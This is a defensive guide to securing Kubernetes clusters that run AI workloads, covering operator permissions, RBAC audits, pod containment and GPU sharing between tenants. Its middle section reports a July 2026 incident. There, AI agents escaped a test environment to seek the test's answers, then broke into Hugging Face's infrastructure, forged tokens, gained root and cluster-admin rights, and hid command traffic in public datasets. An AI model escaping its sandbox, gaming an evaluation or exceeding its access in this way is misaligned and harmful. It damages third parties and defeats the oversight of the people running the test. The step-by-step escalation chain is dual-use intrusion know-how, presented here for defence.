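Leaked credentials often stay usable for a long time. In *OWASP Top 10 Kubernetes Security Risks Explained*, McDaniel (2026) reports that GitGuardian researchers reached 44 live clusters through leaked secrets, and that 30% had been exposed this way for more than two years. GitGuardian sells software that finds leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but reaching a live cluster is strong evidence that the secret still worked.

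### Operators as holders of standing power

An operator holds its permissions at all times and can use them without anyone logging in or approving anything. Administrators often accept the rights listed in its manifest, the file that describes what to install, without reading them.

In *OperTraitors*, a September study for Unit 42, Yakim (2026) tried to measure how many of the permissions granted to Kubernetes operators are unnecessary. Yakim's tool, OperTraitor, collects the RBAC rules of operators installed on a cluster or listed in OperatorHub, a public catalogue. A language model helps compare these permissions with each operator's documented functions, and the tool calculates a risk score from the difference. Yakim found abandoned operators with excessive permissions in the catalogue, and reports that developers often request wildcard permissions to avoid installation problems.

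The strongest result is CVE-2026-6389, a vendor-confirmed flaw in Prometurbo, an agent that passes application measurements to IBM's Turbonomic platform. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), versions 8.16.0 to 8.17.6 could read every secret in the cluster. IBM scored the flaw at 8.8 out of 10, offered no workaround and fixed it in version 8.18.0. An attacker first has to take over the agent or its service account, so the flaw can make a small break-in much worse but doesn't provide a way into the cluster.

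Unit 42's broader claims deserve some caution because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for securing clusters and identities. Yakim also predicts that AI-driven operators will turn unused rights into active threats, which is plausible, but the tool did not measure it. Documentation rarely lists every permission a program needs, so a model that relies on it may label necessary rights as excessive.

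RBAC Atlas (2026), an automated survey of 257 open-source Kubernetes projects, found that 203 of them requested permissions in June, and that 171 of those (84%) requested at least one it rates as critical. The rating reflects how dangerous a permission is, and a project may well need it. A project can also have more critical findings but less access. An early version of the operator for AIStore, a storage system for AI data, had a wildcard permission over everything and 2 critical findings. A later version replaced the wildcard with 28 specific permissions and had 5 critical findings, although it can do less.

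An ordinary user can also exploit an operator's rights. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (2025) describes how a user restricted to one namespace can create an object there that refers to another namespace. The operator then uses its own rights to act in that second namespace, where the user may not. The researchers judged over 14% of operators potentially vulnerable. Their reports led to seven CVEs, and the affected vendors include Red Hat and NVIDIA.

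The same problem can extend outside the cluster. Config Connector is a Google operator that manages cloud resources through Kubernetes objects. Varonis' *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* describes how Kubernetes checks whether a user may create such an object, while Google Cloud checks whether the operator's account may make the change. Neither checks whether the user should be able to make that change in Google Cloud.

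### What AI operators request, and what they need

NVIDIA's *Security Considerations* explains that the GPU operator's driver and container-toolkit pods need full privileges to access the machine's files and GPUs, load kernel modules and restart the container runtime. Anyone who can create pods in the operator's namespace can therefore become root on every GPU machine, and NVIDIA advises allowing only cluster administrators into that namespace. A site that installs the GPU driver in its machine images can turn off the driver pods, which removes one of the most privileged components.

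The operator's rights over other roles are harder to justify. In November 2025 the contributor lokielse pointed out in *Restrict ClusterRole and ClusterRoleBinding RBAC permissions to managed resources only* that the operator may create, change or delete any cluster role or binding, although it manages only 14 named sets. lokielse proposed restricting changes and deletions to those 14. Creation has to stay unrestricted because RBAC can't limit it by name. The proposal was still open in March 2026.

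lokielse warns that a compromised operator could use this rule to raise its own rights. The rule includes neither "bind" nor "escalate", so Kubernetes' own safeguard should prevent most of that. But an intruder could still delete other teams' roles and lock them out, and the narrower rule would stop this at no cost to the operator. It would not stop an intruder who controls the operator from becoming root on the GPU machines, since starting privileged pods there is the operator's job.

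By contrast, the SR-IOV network operator, which gives pods direct access to fast network cards, can override the safeguard. openSUSE's manifest allows it every action on cluster roles and bindings, including "bind" and "escalate". Anyone who controls this operator can make themselves an administrator of the whole cluster.

Machine-learning tools vary widely in the permissions they get. KubeRay, the operator that runs Ray clusters, gets cluster-wide rights by default, but Ray's *Helm Chart RBAC* describes an installation option that confines them to one namespace. Apache Airflow's *Kubernetes RBAC permissions* recommends a Role if Airflow, a workflow tool, runs its pods in a single namespace. According to *Kubernetes RBAC*, from the machine-learning orchestrator Union, one Union component can take any action on secrets, roles and service accounts across the cluster, whereas the monitoring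 component can only read.

| Software | Default or published rights | What it probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| GPU operator | Privileged pods; changes to any cluster role | Privileged pods; changes to its own 14 roles and bindings |
| SR-IOV network operator | Every action on cluster roles and bindings | Named actions on its own roles |
| KubeRay | Cluster-wide role | Rights in the namespaces where Ray runs |
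| Union | Every action on secrets and roles, cluster-wide | Much less, if administrators create the namespaces themselves |
| Airflow | Advice to use a Role for a single namespace | The same |

Vendors reduce such rights when someone complains. Red Hat's data science operator had administrator rights over the entire cluster until a developer asked in Red Hat's *Reduce permissions in rhods-operator CSV* for a role with only the rights it needed, partly because a simple bug could damage customers' other work. On OKD, the community version of Red Hat's OpenShift, administrators can limit rights themselves by tying the operators in a namespace to a restricted service account.

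### Auditing permissions

To review permissions, the administrator first lists every ClusterRoleBinding and the RoleBindings in each namespace, then adds up what each user, group and service account may do. The anonymous user, its group and the built-in group system:authenticated need special attention. The last includes every employee and every service account, so a right granted to it reaches every pod that has a token. In *Guarding the gates*, McCune and Savla (2026) searched more than 65,000 clusters for dangerous grants to these three.

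A review of RBAC permissions needs to cover combinations as well as wildcards. In *Why your RBAC linter misses privilege escalation chains*, Giordano (2026) notes that kube-linter, a common checking tool, finds wildcards and cluster-administrator bindings but misses indirect routes. The data scientists' role would pass such a check, since its danger came from a service account next to it. Giordano recommends kube-chainsaw for finding these chains. Andrew Martin, who heads the security company ControlPlane, dismisses static analysis of RBAC altogether in KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026) and says the company built formal models instead. A cluster with 16 machines doesn't need formal models. Its administrator can list the dozen or so most powerful service accounts and check who can create pods in each one's namespace, read its secrets or issue its tokens.

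Unused rights are easier to find than dangerous combinations of rights. The API server's audit log records who did what, and DevToCash's *Build a Kubernetes RBAC Right-Sizing Agent* (2026) points out that each entry also names the binding that allowed the request. The article proposes comparing the rights granted with those used over 90 days, then suggesting a narrower role for a person to review. The reviewer can keep rights that 90 days of use may not include, such as those an operator needs only for a yearly upgrade or for recovery after a failure. The log also doesn't record commands that a monitoring tool runs directly through a kubelet.

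**Each namespace should contain work that needs similar protection**, and powerful service accounts should never share one with users who can create pods. This separation has limits because pods from different namespaces can run on the same machine. Martin warns that someone who escapes a container doing harmless work may then reach sensitive data. In 2022, Prisma Cloud, also part of Palo Alto Networks, found powerful credentials on every machine in 62.5% of the Kubernetes platforms it examined. In half of the platforms, one container escape was enough to take over the cluster. The example cluster's administrator should therefore run central components such as the release tool on a small machine without GPUs that doesn't accept user pods, but the GPU operator's driver pods have to stay on the GPU machines.

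The administrator next deletes tokens that never expire, starting with those in release tools outside the cluster, and replaces them with tokens that last minutes or hours. Pods that don't call the API server should get no token. Withholding the token rarely breaks a plain model server, and any failure is immediate and easy to reverse.

**Administrators should repeat the review after every installation and upgrade**, because new versions can add rights. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the GPU operator contain several examples. Version 26.3.2 added an option to attach pod labels to GPU measurements. Turning it on lets the measuring component read the descriptions of all pods in the cluster. Version 26.7.1 let another component delete certain objects that describe machines, and 26.7.2 relaxed restrictions on two components under OpenShift. Each change has a sensible purpose, but most appear among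 the bug fixes, where an administrator looking for security changes might overlook them. Comparing the old and new manifests before the upgrade takes a few minutes and shows every added right.

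## Containing a compromised pod

RBAC rules limit what a pod can request from the API server, but code inside the pod can also try to attack the machine it runs on, the surrounding network and the machine's cloud account. Administrators of AI clusters should expect some of that code to be hostile, because pipelines load datasets and models from strangers, and a flaw in the loading software can let a malicious dataset or model run code.

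An intruder in one pod has four boundaries to cross: from the pod to its machine, from the machine to the API server, from the cluster to other clusters, and from the cluster to the cloud account. In July 2026, intruders at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for the public, crossed all four in one weekend.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruders were AI agents from OpenAI that had left a test environment and were looking for the test's solutions. Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The agents took 17,613 recorded actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* reports that the campaign lasted four and a half days and that the agents spent about two and a half of those days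 inside Hugging Face's systems.

The agents got in through the workers that process datasets uploaded by users. The company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes two flaws in the software that loads those datasets. One let a dataset make the worker return files from the worker's pod, including passwords and tokens. The other let text in a dataset's settings run as code. A list of approved remote addresses had blocked the agents' earlier attempts to make the loader contact other systems. *Every credential was a read* (2026), an analysis by Delinea, which sells access-management software, points out that the list didn't cover local files.

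The agents carried out 44% of their actions on Saturday 11 July. Both Delinea and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* give times for the main steps that day.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents gained |
|---|---|
| 10:10 | The service account token of a dataset worker's pod |
| 19:53 | Root on a machine |
| 19:59 | Read access to an internal database, with a password from the pod |
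| 20:23 to 21:32 | The cluster's secrets, including one object with 136 keys |
| 21:23 | Access to the company's private network |
| 22:43 | Administrator rights on other clusters |

The agents took about twelve and a half hours to go from the first token to administrator rights on other clusters, which fits the "under 13 hours" in OpenAI's technical report. They needed almost ten of those hours to get root on a machine and less than three for everything after that.

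OpenAI and Hugging Face differ on how far the agents got. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 workers, had administrator-equivalent rights on one connected cluster and created a privileged pod in another. Hugging Face reports that they gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second, and Delinea adds that they reached most of the clusters that accepted the same credential. Hugging Face's higher count is more credible because it has its own clusters' logs.

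### What they reached, and what Hugging Face rebuilt

According to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain the test's challenges and solutions. They also read records of dataset searches and the internal database, but noze reports that network logs rule out bulk copying from the database. OpenAI says they also downloaded four private code repositories. They could write to some repositories and proposed a code change to probe the automated build system, but trackr.live reports that a policy restricting what could run there blocked malicious changes to build scripts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

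Hugging Face's systems also denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The agents' aims also helped limit the damage. An intruder who wanted to delete data would have had the same access, but Delinea notes that these agents sent every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which tests whether the request would succeed without carrying it out.

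Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials, then began replacing others as a precaution. Identifying the stolen credentials was difficult because the agents had encoded their traffic. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets, according to noze. The company's disclosure doesn't include the number of machines it rebuilt. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that it rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. That is plausible because someone with administrator rights on a cluster can alter every machine in it, but a figure from Hugging Face would be stronger evidence.

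### From the pod to its machine

Stronger sandboxes reduce the risk that a program escapes its container through a kernel flaw, but the agents got root on the machine without one. They had obtained the identity of a storage driver, software that attaches storage to pods, and its role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. They used that identity to create a privileged pod with the machine's whole filesystem mounted. Hugging Face had no policy that rejected such pods.

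Kubernetes has three built-in levels of pod security rules. An administrator assigns a level to each namespace, and the API server rejects new pods that break that level's rules. The "privileged" level allows everything. "Baseline" forbids privileged containers, mounting directories from the host machine and using the host's network. "Restricted" also requires programs to run as an ordinary user and to give up most special kernel rights. Either of the stricter levels would have blocked the agents' pod.

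However, the storage driver itself needs privileged pods, as does the GPU operator, so their namespaces have to stay at the most permissive level. An intruder who can create pods in any namespace will choose one of those. The administrator therefore also has to remove the driver's right to create pods, or add an admission policy that lists who may create them in the privileged namespaces. Normally, only administrators and Kubernetes' own controllers need to be on that list.

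The rules also don't affect pods that are already running. OpenAI describes a second route to root, in which an agent used the kubelet to enter an existing privileged workload. Once the agents had root, they built a self-restarting fleet across eleven machines, so deleting pods would not have removed the agents. After an intrusion like this, administrators should turn on the stricter rules before cleaning up, and rebuild the machines.

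### The machine's identity

The agents first impersonated a machine, which let them get the storage driver's identity. Cloud providers run a metadata service, an internal address where software on a rented machine can fetch temporary credentials for that machine. Hugging Face's pods could reach this service. On Amazon's managed Kubernetes, machines use these credentials to identify themselves to the API server, so code in a dataset worker could identify itself as the machine it ran on.

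Hugging Face has since blocked the metadata service for all pods. Delinea considers this the most effective single change in the whole chain, and it is easy to make with a firewall rule. On AWS, administrators can also require the newer version of the service and limit its replies to one network hop, which keeps them from reaching an ordinary pod. A pod on the machine's own network can still reach the service, which is another reason to apply the baseline rules. Blocking the service will break pods that use cloud storage unless they get their own credentials. The large cloud providers can issue short-lived credentials to a particular service account, limited to a single storage bucket if that is all the pod needs.

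Kubernetes can also limit what a machine's identity may do, and these limits partly worked here. OpenAI reports that one agent with a machine's credentials could read information about that machine and its pod, but that the API server refused its requests for wider lists and for secrets.

The gap was that a kubelet has to request service account tokens for the pods on its machine, so anyone who holds the machine's identity can request them too. The agents obtained storage driver tokens valid for 24 hours. Storage drivers usually run on every machine, and **an intruder on any one machine can use any right given to software that runs on all of them**. On the example cluster, this applies to the GPU driver pods and monitoring agents on all 16 machines. An administrator with little time should review the service accounts of those pods and monitoring agents first.

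A newer Kubernetes feature, on by default since version 1.33, restricts which services a kubelet may request tokens for. According to trackr.live, it very likely would not have stopped this step, because almost every pod already has a token for the API server and the feature doesn't check whose token the kubelet requests.

Blocking the metadata service would not have fully contained the agents. The worker's environment variables, settings a program receives when it starts, held cloud keys and the database password. OpenAI also says an agent used a worker's service account token to read the secret for the tool that manages access to the clusters. In Hugging Face's version, as Delinea presents it, the agents read the secrets using root access on a machine and tokens they had obtained for other accounts. If OpenAI is right, the worker's own permissions were too broad, and only narrowing them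 would have closed that route.

### Keys stored in the cluster

Hugging Face traced everything the agents did afterwards to the object with 136 keys. Encrypting the cluster's database would not have protected that object, because the API server decrypts a secret for anyone with permission to read it.

The harvested secrets included the private key Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. As with Slurm's web tokens, anyone who holds the key can keep making valid tokens, and the service that normally issues them has no record of the forged ones. Delinea reports that Hugging Face saw forged tokens used only to read the agents' own private datasets. This conflicts with OpenAI's report that an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

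A signing key belongs in a hardware module or a cloud key service that signs data but never releases the key. An intruder then can't steal the key, but can still request forged tokens through a compromised service that is allowed to have anything signed. trackr.live therefore recommends putting a small signing service in front of the key to check whom each token is for and how long it will last. However, nobody can get a new token while the key service is down. Replacing a stolen key takes effect gradually, because programs that check tokens may keep the old public key in memory for hours.

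The 136 keys also included a reusable one for adding machines to the company's private Tailscale network, and the agents used it to enroll 181 machines. The key's label marked these machines as part of the automated build system, so they could reach that system's internal network. Tailscale recommends a store that hands out only short-lived credentials, or a proxy that adds the credential to each request so that the pod never holds it. Tailscale sells such a proxy, and says that short-lived credentials take so much work to set up that people don't do it. A site that can't manage either for every key should start with keys that give access to other systems, such as network keys and cluster credentials, and can leave a key that only allows reading performance statistics until later.

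### One credential for several clusters

Hugging Face's engineers reached its clusters through an access broker, a service that forwards their requests to the right cluster. The broker used the same credential for many clusters, and Hugging Face had bound that credential to system:masters, a built-in Kubernetes group with unlimited access that RBAC rules can't restrict. With the stolen credential, the agents could also list the broker's destinations, which OpenAI puts at about 54. Hugging Face acknowledged that it had misconfigured the broker.

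If each cluster has its own credential, an intruder who takes over one cluster gets only that cluster's credential. The credentials must also be stored separately, since keeping 54 credentials in one secret would be no safer than sharing a single credential. Each should have a limited role instead of membership in system:masters. Administrators still need full rights in emergencies, but they can keep a credential with those rights offline and raise an alert whenever anyone uses it.

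Separate credentials also make the logs more useful, because when many clusters accept the same credential, an investigator can't tell from it where an intruder stole it. However, administrators have more credentials to renew. The example organisation has a single Kubernetes cluster, so the rule would start to matter if someone added a test cluster and copied the release tool's credential to it.

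### Network policy

By default, a Kubernetes pod can connect to every other pod and, unless a firewall blocks it, to the internet. A network policy lists the connections that certain pods may make or accept. Kubernetes accepts the policy even if the cluster's network software doesn't enforce it, so administrators should test it by trying a forbidden connection from inside a pod.

Suppose a team on the example cluster evaluates models on datasets from outside the organisation. Its loading pod needs very few connections.

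| Destination | Rule for the loading pod |
|---|---|
| Internal store with copies of the datasets | Allow |
| The cluster's name service | Allow |
| API server | Block, and give the pod no token |
| Metadata service | Block |
| Pods of other teams | Block |
| Internet | Block, and let a separate pod fetch approved datasets |

Standard network policies always allow traffic between a pod and its own machine, so the kubelet there still has to reject unauthorised requests.

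Limits on outgoing traffic at Hugging Face would have hampered the agents but might not have stopped them. The agents sent commands and collected results through ordinary public services, including text-sharing sites and more than a hundred single-use web addresses, rather than through a control server of their own. A blocklist of suspicious sites would have missed these, but a short list of permitted sites would have blocked most of them. However, the agents also used public datasets on Hugging Face itself. OpenAI describes a script on the compromised workers that checked one of these datasets for new commands every five seconds. A network policy filters traffic by address and port, so it can't distinguish a worker fetching a dataset from one fetching commands from the same site.

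The arrangement in the table avoids this problem because the loading pod never contacts the outside site. The separate pod fetches the files without opening them. The loading pod then opens them, but it has no credentials and can send data only to the internal store. The store should let it read only the dataset it is working on. This leaves hostile code with little to steal and few ways out, but the team has to copy each dataset before using it, which is slow for very large ones.

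### Whether automated attackers change the priorities

Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (Willison, 2026), because AI agents can test many more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave far more evidence to interpret. On 11 July the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds. Most of their attempts failed, and Hugging Face remarked that the noise of thousands of failures hid the path that worked (dyb, *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*).

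SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that only the speed and autonomy are new, and the remedies are still limited permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of machine identities. Delinea agrees that a human could have exploited the same gaps. Sites do need these controls, but they should change the order in which they prioritise them. Many organisations tolerate a reachable metadata service or a shared credential because an attacker would have to find and combine several such weaknesses. An automated attacker can try the combinations with little effort, so changes that close a path completely should come before those that only make it harder to find.

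A fast attack also leaves less time to respond. trackr.live reports that Hugging Face's monitoring connected the signals of the attack but didn't raise their severity or alert the engineer on call. An alert at 19:53 that Saturday, when the agents got root on a machine, would have left less than three hours before they reached other clusters. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day.

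A dataset worker has no legitimate reason to request cluster keys, so a single refusal by a key store justifies an alert. Hugging Face's stores refused 84 such requests. trackr.live suggests watching for an identity that checks its own permissions and then requests tokens or creates a privileged pod. The audit log that records this is off by default on Amazon's managed Kubernetes. SANS recommends decoy credentials, arguing that AI agents can't easily tell them from real ones. The OpenAI agents tested credentials they found to see whether they worked, which would trigger an alarm if one were a decoy.

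Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack log in hours, and says this work would usually take days. It first tried hosted models, but they refused to process the attackers' commands, so it ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. The company advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

A small team like the example cluster's can't watch alerts all night, but it can set up the cluster to cut off a loading pod's network access automatically when that pod triggers a serious alert. A false alarm would interrupt one evaluation, which the team can restart in the morning.

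## Sharing GPU nodes between tenants in Kubernetes

Network policies and narrow permissions keep an intruder in one pod away from other machines, but other pods run on the same machine and may even use the same GPU. On the example cluster's 16 Kubernetes machines, those pods can belong to another team.

### How a pod receives a GPU

Kubernetes originally relied on device plugins for GPUs. A device plugin is a program on each GPU machine that tells the kubelet which GPUs are there. Kubernetes' *DRA Driver for NVIDIA GPUs Overview* describes how this reduces GPUs to a number that Kubernetes can count. When a pod requests one GPU, three things happen:

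1. The Kubernetes scheduler finds a machine with a free GPU.
2. The kubelet there picks one from the plugin's list and asks the plugin how to attach it.
3. The container runtime adds that GPU's device files to the container.

The separation between pods depends on the runtime adding only the right files.

Dynamic resource allocation (DRA) supports requests that a device plugin can't express, such as "a partition with at least 20 GB" or "one GPU for these two pods". A vendor's DRA driver publishes each machine's devices and their properties. A pod refers to a ResourceClaim, an object that describes the device it needs. The scheduler assigns a specific device to the claim, and the driver on the device's machine prepares it and passes it to the container runtime.

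DRA has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.34 (Kubernetes, 2025), and administrators can no longer turn it off. But a cluster uses it for GPUs only after someone installs a DRA driver. According to NVIDIA, its GPU operator has managed such a driver since version 26.7, but a cluster can't combine this with the operator's older device plugin setup. Many sites will therefore keep using the device plugin for some time.

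Claims also change who can share a GPU. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* explains that several pods can refer to the same claim if they are in its namespace. A data scientist who can create pods in the "research" namespace could attach one to a colleague's claim there and run on that GPU. Teams that shouldn't share GPUs need separate namespaces. A claim's status records which device it received, so permission to change that status is sensitive too. Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* describes narrower permissions for changing it, introduced in version 1.36, and advises giving each DRA component only those it needs.

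### How a pod can get a GPU it was not assigned

NVIDIA's container runtime can use an environment variable, NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES, to determine which GPUs to add to a container. Anyone who writes a container image or pod specification can also set this variable. Anyscale, a company that sells a managed version of Ray, describes a pod that requested one GPU but had access to all eight on its machine because its image set the variable to "all". Administrators who followed NVIDIA's older instructions made this runtime the default for every pod, so a pod that requested no GPUs might also have received some.

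The defaults have been safer since version 25.10, when the GPU operator began using the Container Device Interface, a standard way for a runtime to attach devices. According to NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support*, a pod that relies on the variable must now also name the "nvidia" runtime class. An image no longer gets extra GPUs by accident, but a user who wants them can still name the class. An admission policy should therefore reject pods outside the operator's namespace that name it. Some older workloads do so unnecessarily, and their owners will have to remove the line.

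The runtime also has a setting that determines whether it honours the variable in unprivileged containers. According to Bottlerocket's *nvidia-container-runtime*, this setting is off by default on Bottlerocket, an AWS Linux system for running containers. Administrators of other systems should check the setting. Before turning it off, they should make sure that their device plugin doesn't use the variable to pass on its GPU assignments, or legitimate pods will lose their GPUs. Bottlerocket passes these assignments as mounted files instead.

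The GPU operator's NRI plugin, which is off by default, gives pods another route to GPUs. When it is on, a pod in any namespace can use an annotation to request a particular GPU by its identifier. NVIDIA's page mentions no check that Kubernetes has assigned that GPU to the pod, and the identifiers are not secret, since a pod can list the identifiers of the GPUs it uses. Requests for all of a machine's GPUs work only in the operator's namespace unless an administrator adds other namespaces. Administrators of clusters with several tenants should leave the plugin off or reject the annotation from ordinary users.

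DRA's administrative access feature lets monitoring and repair tools open GPUs that other pods are using. When a claim requests this access, the scheduler skips its usual checks and doesn't count the GPU as taken. Kubernetes' *KEP-5018* (2025), the feature's design document, assumes that administrators will only read from the device, but leaves it to each vendor's driver to prevent writes.

Some Kubernetes resource claims can give pods access to GPUs that other tenants are using. Before version 1.33, administrators had to install their own policy to restrict this access. The API server now accepts such claims only in namespaces with a particular label. The feature became stable in version 1.36 and is on by default, so anyone who can label a namespace and create claims in it can get this access. Organisations that let teams manage their own namespaces should withhold the right to change labels.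 Disabling the feature doesn't stop pods that already have the access.

Bugs can have the same effect as loose settings. Version 26.3.3 of the GPU operator fixed an error that gave GPU pods every InfiniBand device on their machine, including network interfaces meant for other workloads. Administrators can catch many such faults by starting two ordinary pods after each upgrade, one that requests a single GPU and one that requests none, and listing the devices visible to each.

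### Four ways to allocate a GPU

The simplest arrangement gives each pod a whole GPU. The other three let several pods use one GPU at the same time or in turns.

**Time-slicing** makes the GPU switch rapidly between programs. The administrator configures Kubernetes to count each GPU as, say, four. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that there is no memory or fault isolation between the pods. The GPU gives equal time to each process, and a pod can start any number of processes. If one tenant runs a single process and another runs nine, the second gets 90% of the GPU's time. The administrator may struggle to identify the tenant responsible, because NVIDIA's monitoring tool can't attribute a time-sliced GPU's measurements to containers.

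**The Multi-Process Service (MPS)** runs several programs on a GPU simultaneously. Each program has its own GPU address space, so it can't directly read another's data. But NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that a fatal fault in one program affects every program on that GPU. If another of those programs also uses a second GPU, the fault stops the programs there too. Administrators can cap each program's memory and share of the GPU's processing capacity, but the processing cap doesn't guarantee a program that share.

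MPS suits Kubernetes poorly for other reasons. Kubernetes normally stops containers with signals, and killing an MPS program with a signal can corrupt or hang the others. MPS also restricts each server to one UID by default, but this doesn't separate two teams whose images use the same UID. In its multi-user mode, all users appear as root, and NVIDIA tells administrators to enable this mode only if they can disregard isolation between users. Support for MPS in the DRA driver is still an early version and off by default, according to Kubernetes' *GPU sharing with Multi-Process Service*.

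Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) consider weak fault isolation the obstacle to using MPS on multi-tenant clusters. They designed a version that uses software to contain memory-related faults, the most common type. If NVIDIA adopted something similar, one tenant's bug would stop another tenant's work less often, though the tenants would still compete for the same processor.

**Multi-Instance GPU (MIG)** divides the GPU in hardware. NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide* says that each partition has its own processors, cache banks, memory controllers and paths to memory, so a busy neighbour shouldn't slow it down. A fault in one partition shouldn't affect the others. Administrators can time-slice a partition, but the pods sharing it have no more protection from one another than pods on a time-sliced GPU.

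| Method | Memory | Faults | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | Not isolated | Not isolated | Equal time per process, no guarantee per pod |
| MPS | Separate address spaces, optional limits | One fatal fault affects every program on the GPU | Optional caps, nothing reserved |
| MIG | Separate hardware paths | Isolated | A reserved share of the GPU |
| Whole GPU | No other pod on the GPU | Isolated from pods on other GPUs | All of the GPU, but shared links to others |

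### What researchers have found between GPU tenants

The table describes these methods as NVIDIA designed them. Researchers have since found leaks between MIG partitions and even between whole GPUs.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) studies the GH200, an NVIDIA module that combines a processor with a GPU that can read the processor's memory directly. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. After 256 reads by default, it notifies the driver, which moves the data to the GPU's own memory. All MIG partitions share one pool of counters and one driver. A spy program in one partition can therefore detect another tenant's activity by reading its own data repeatedly and timing the moves. The spy's data moves late or not at all when the other tenant's program takes over a counter or keeps the driver busy.

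The researchers used these delays to identify which language model another tenant was running, with about 90% accuracy. They also estimated the number of tokens it processed, with an average error of 4.6. The spy could learn about a tenant that used no GPU, because some ordinary memory operations on the processor also delay the moves.

Two cooperating programs in different partitions could use the counters to send each other about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 4,096-bit key from a restricted pod would take half a second, but leaking a 100 GB checkpoint would take about three years.

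NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't require shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that the leak reveals much less than a stolen file would. For two teams in one company, it hardly matters if one learns which model the other serves. But a hosting company's customers may be competitors, and the company can't assume that MIG hides what each one runs. The result comes from one type of machine, and GPUs that don't move memory this way may not have the same weakness.

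Whole GPUs also leak information when NVLink connects them. *NVBleed* (Zhang and Marquez, 2025) showed that an attacker can infer what another GPU is doing from traffic on the link. The attack distinguished 18 applications within one virtual machine. On Google Cloud, it also worked between virtual machines and identified the 3D character another user was rendering, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 88%.

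Rowhammer attacks may be worse because they change data rather than only revealing activity. A program reads certain rows of memory so fast that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another tenant. *GPUHammer* (2025) considers tenants who time-slice a GPU with error correction turned off. *GPUBreach* (2026) uses bit flips to gain higher privileges and includes containers that share a GPU under Kubernetes. *GPUThor* (2026) extends the attacks to GPUs with error correction turned on, so turning it on is no longer a sufficient defence.

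Giving each tenant a whole GPU doesn't fully prevent Rowhammer attacks. *GPUThor* also covers a program that has the GPU to itself and alters the tables that control memory access to try to become root on the machine. These attacks target workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, such as the RTX A6000. *GPUBreach* leaves out MIG and the high-bandwidth memory in server GPUs because nobody had shown Rowhammer on them at the time, but it cites an NVIDIA notice that newer generations may be affected. Sites that use workstation cards should reserve each machine for tenants who trust one another.

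### 128 GPUs or 896 partitions

The example cluster's Kubernetes machines have 128 GPUs. If the GPU model allows seven partitions per GPU, the cluster can offer 896 partitions. The A30 allows only four, according to NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles*, so the same number of A30s would give 512.

| Choice | Pods at once | What the site gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Whole GPUs | 128 | Capacity that small models leave idle |
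| Four partitions per GPU | 512 | Room for models that need more than a quarter of a GPU |
| Seven partitions per GPU | 896 | Room for all but small models, and some memory |
| Four time slices per GPU | 512 | Isolation of memory, faults and performance |

Partitioning a GPU reduces usable memory as well as flexibility. NVIDIA says that a GB200 can be split into two partitions of 93 GB or seven of 23 GB. The seven smaller partitions total 161 GB, compared with 186 GB for the two larger ones. That 25 GB difference would add up to 3.2 TB across 128 GPUs.

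A compromised machine also affects more people when its GPUs are partitioned. An intruder who gains root on an eight-GPU machine can reach at most eight GPU pods if each pod has a whole GPU, but up to 56 if each GPU is split into seven partitions. Those pods may hold several teams' models, prompts and storage credentials.

Sharing GPUs can greatly increase the work a cluster does. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes speech models that occupied whole GPUs but used only a fraction of the memory. In its tests of a voice service, MIG, which provides stronger isolation, handled about 1.00 request per second per GPU, compared with about 0.76 for time-slicing. Time-slicing is more flexible for pods that are idle most of the day, since any of them can use the full GPU when the others are idle.

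### What tenants on one machine still share

MIG divides only the GPU. Ordinary containers on different partitions still share the machine's kernel and NVIDIA driver, and researchers have found container escapes through NVIDIA's container tools and drivers.

The node also runs the GPU operator's privileged pods. According to NVIDIA, some of them can see all processes on the node and use its inter-process communication channels. If a tenant takes over one of these pods, the boundaries between GPU partitions no longer protect other tenants.

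Smaller connections between a container and its host are easy to overlook. In Red Hat's *Nvidia GPU Operator* bug report, a customer's penetration testers found that a GPU container could reach the socket of an NVIDIA background service that runs for the whole machine, though the customer had not deliberately mounted it. A flaw in that service would be exposed to every container with such access, but the report does not show that anyone could attack another tenant through the socket.

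### Stronger boundaries around a pod

User namespaces are the additional boundary with the least overhead. They map root inside a container to an ordinary UID on the machine, so a program that escapes the container has few rights. They don't currently work for GPU pods. According to NVIDIA's documentation, the container fails to start because a setup program runs with too few rights to read a file it needs. The example cluster can still use user namespaces for pods that only load and check datasets, which are among the pods most likely to receive hostile input.

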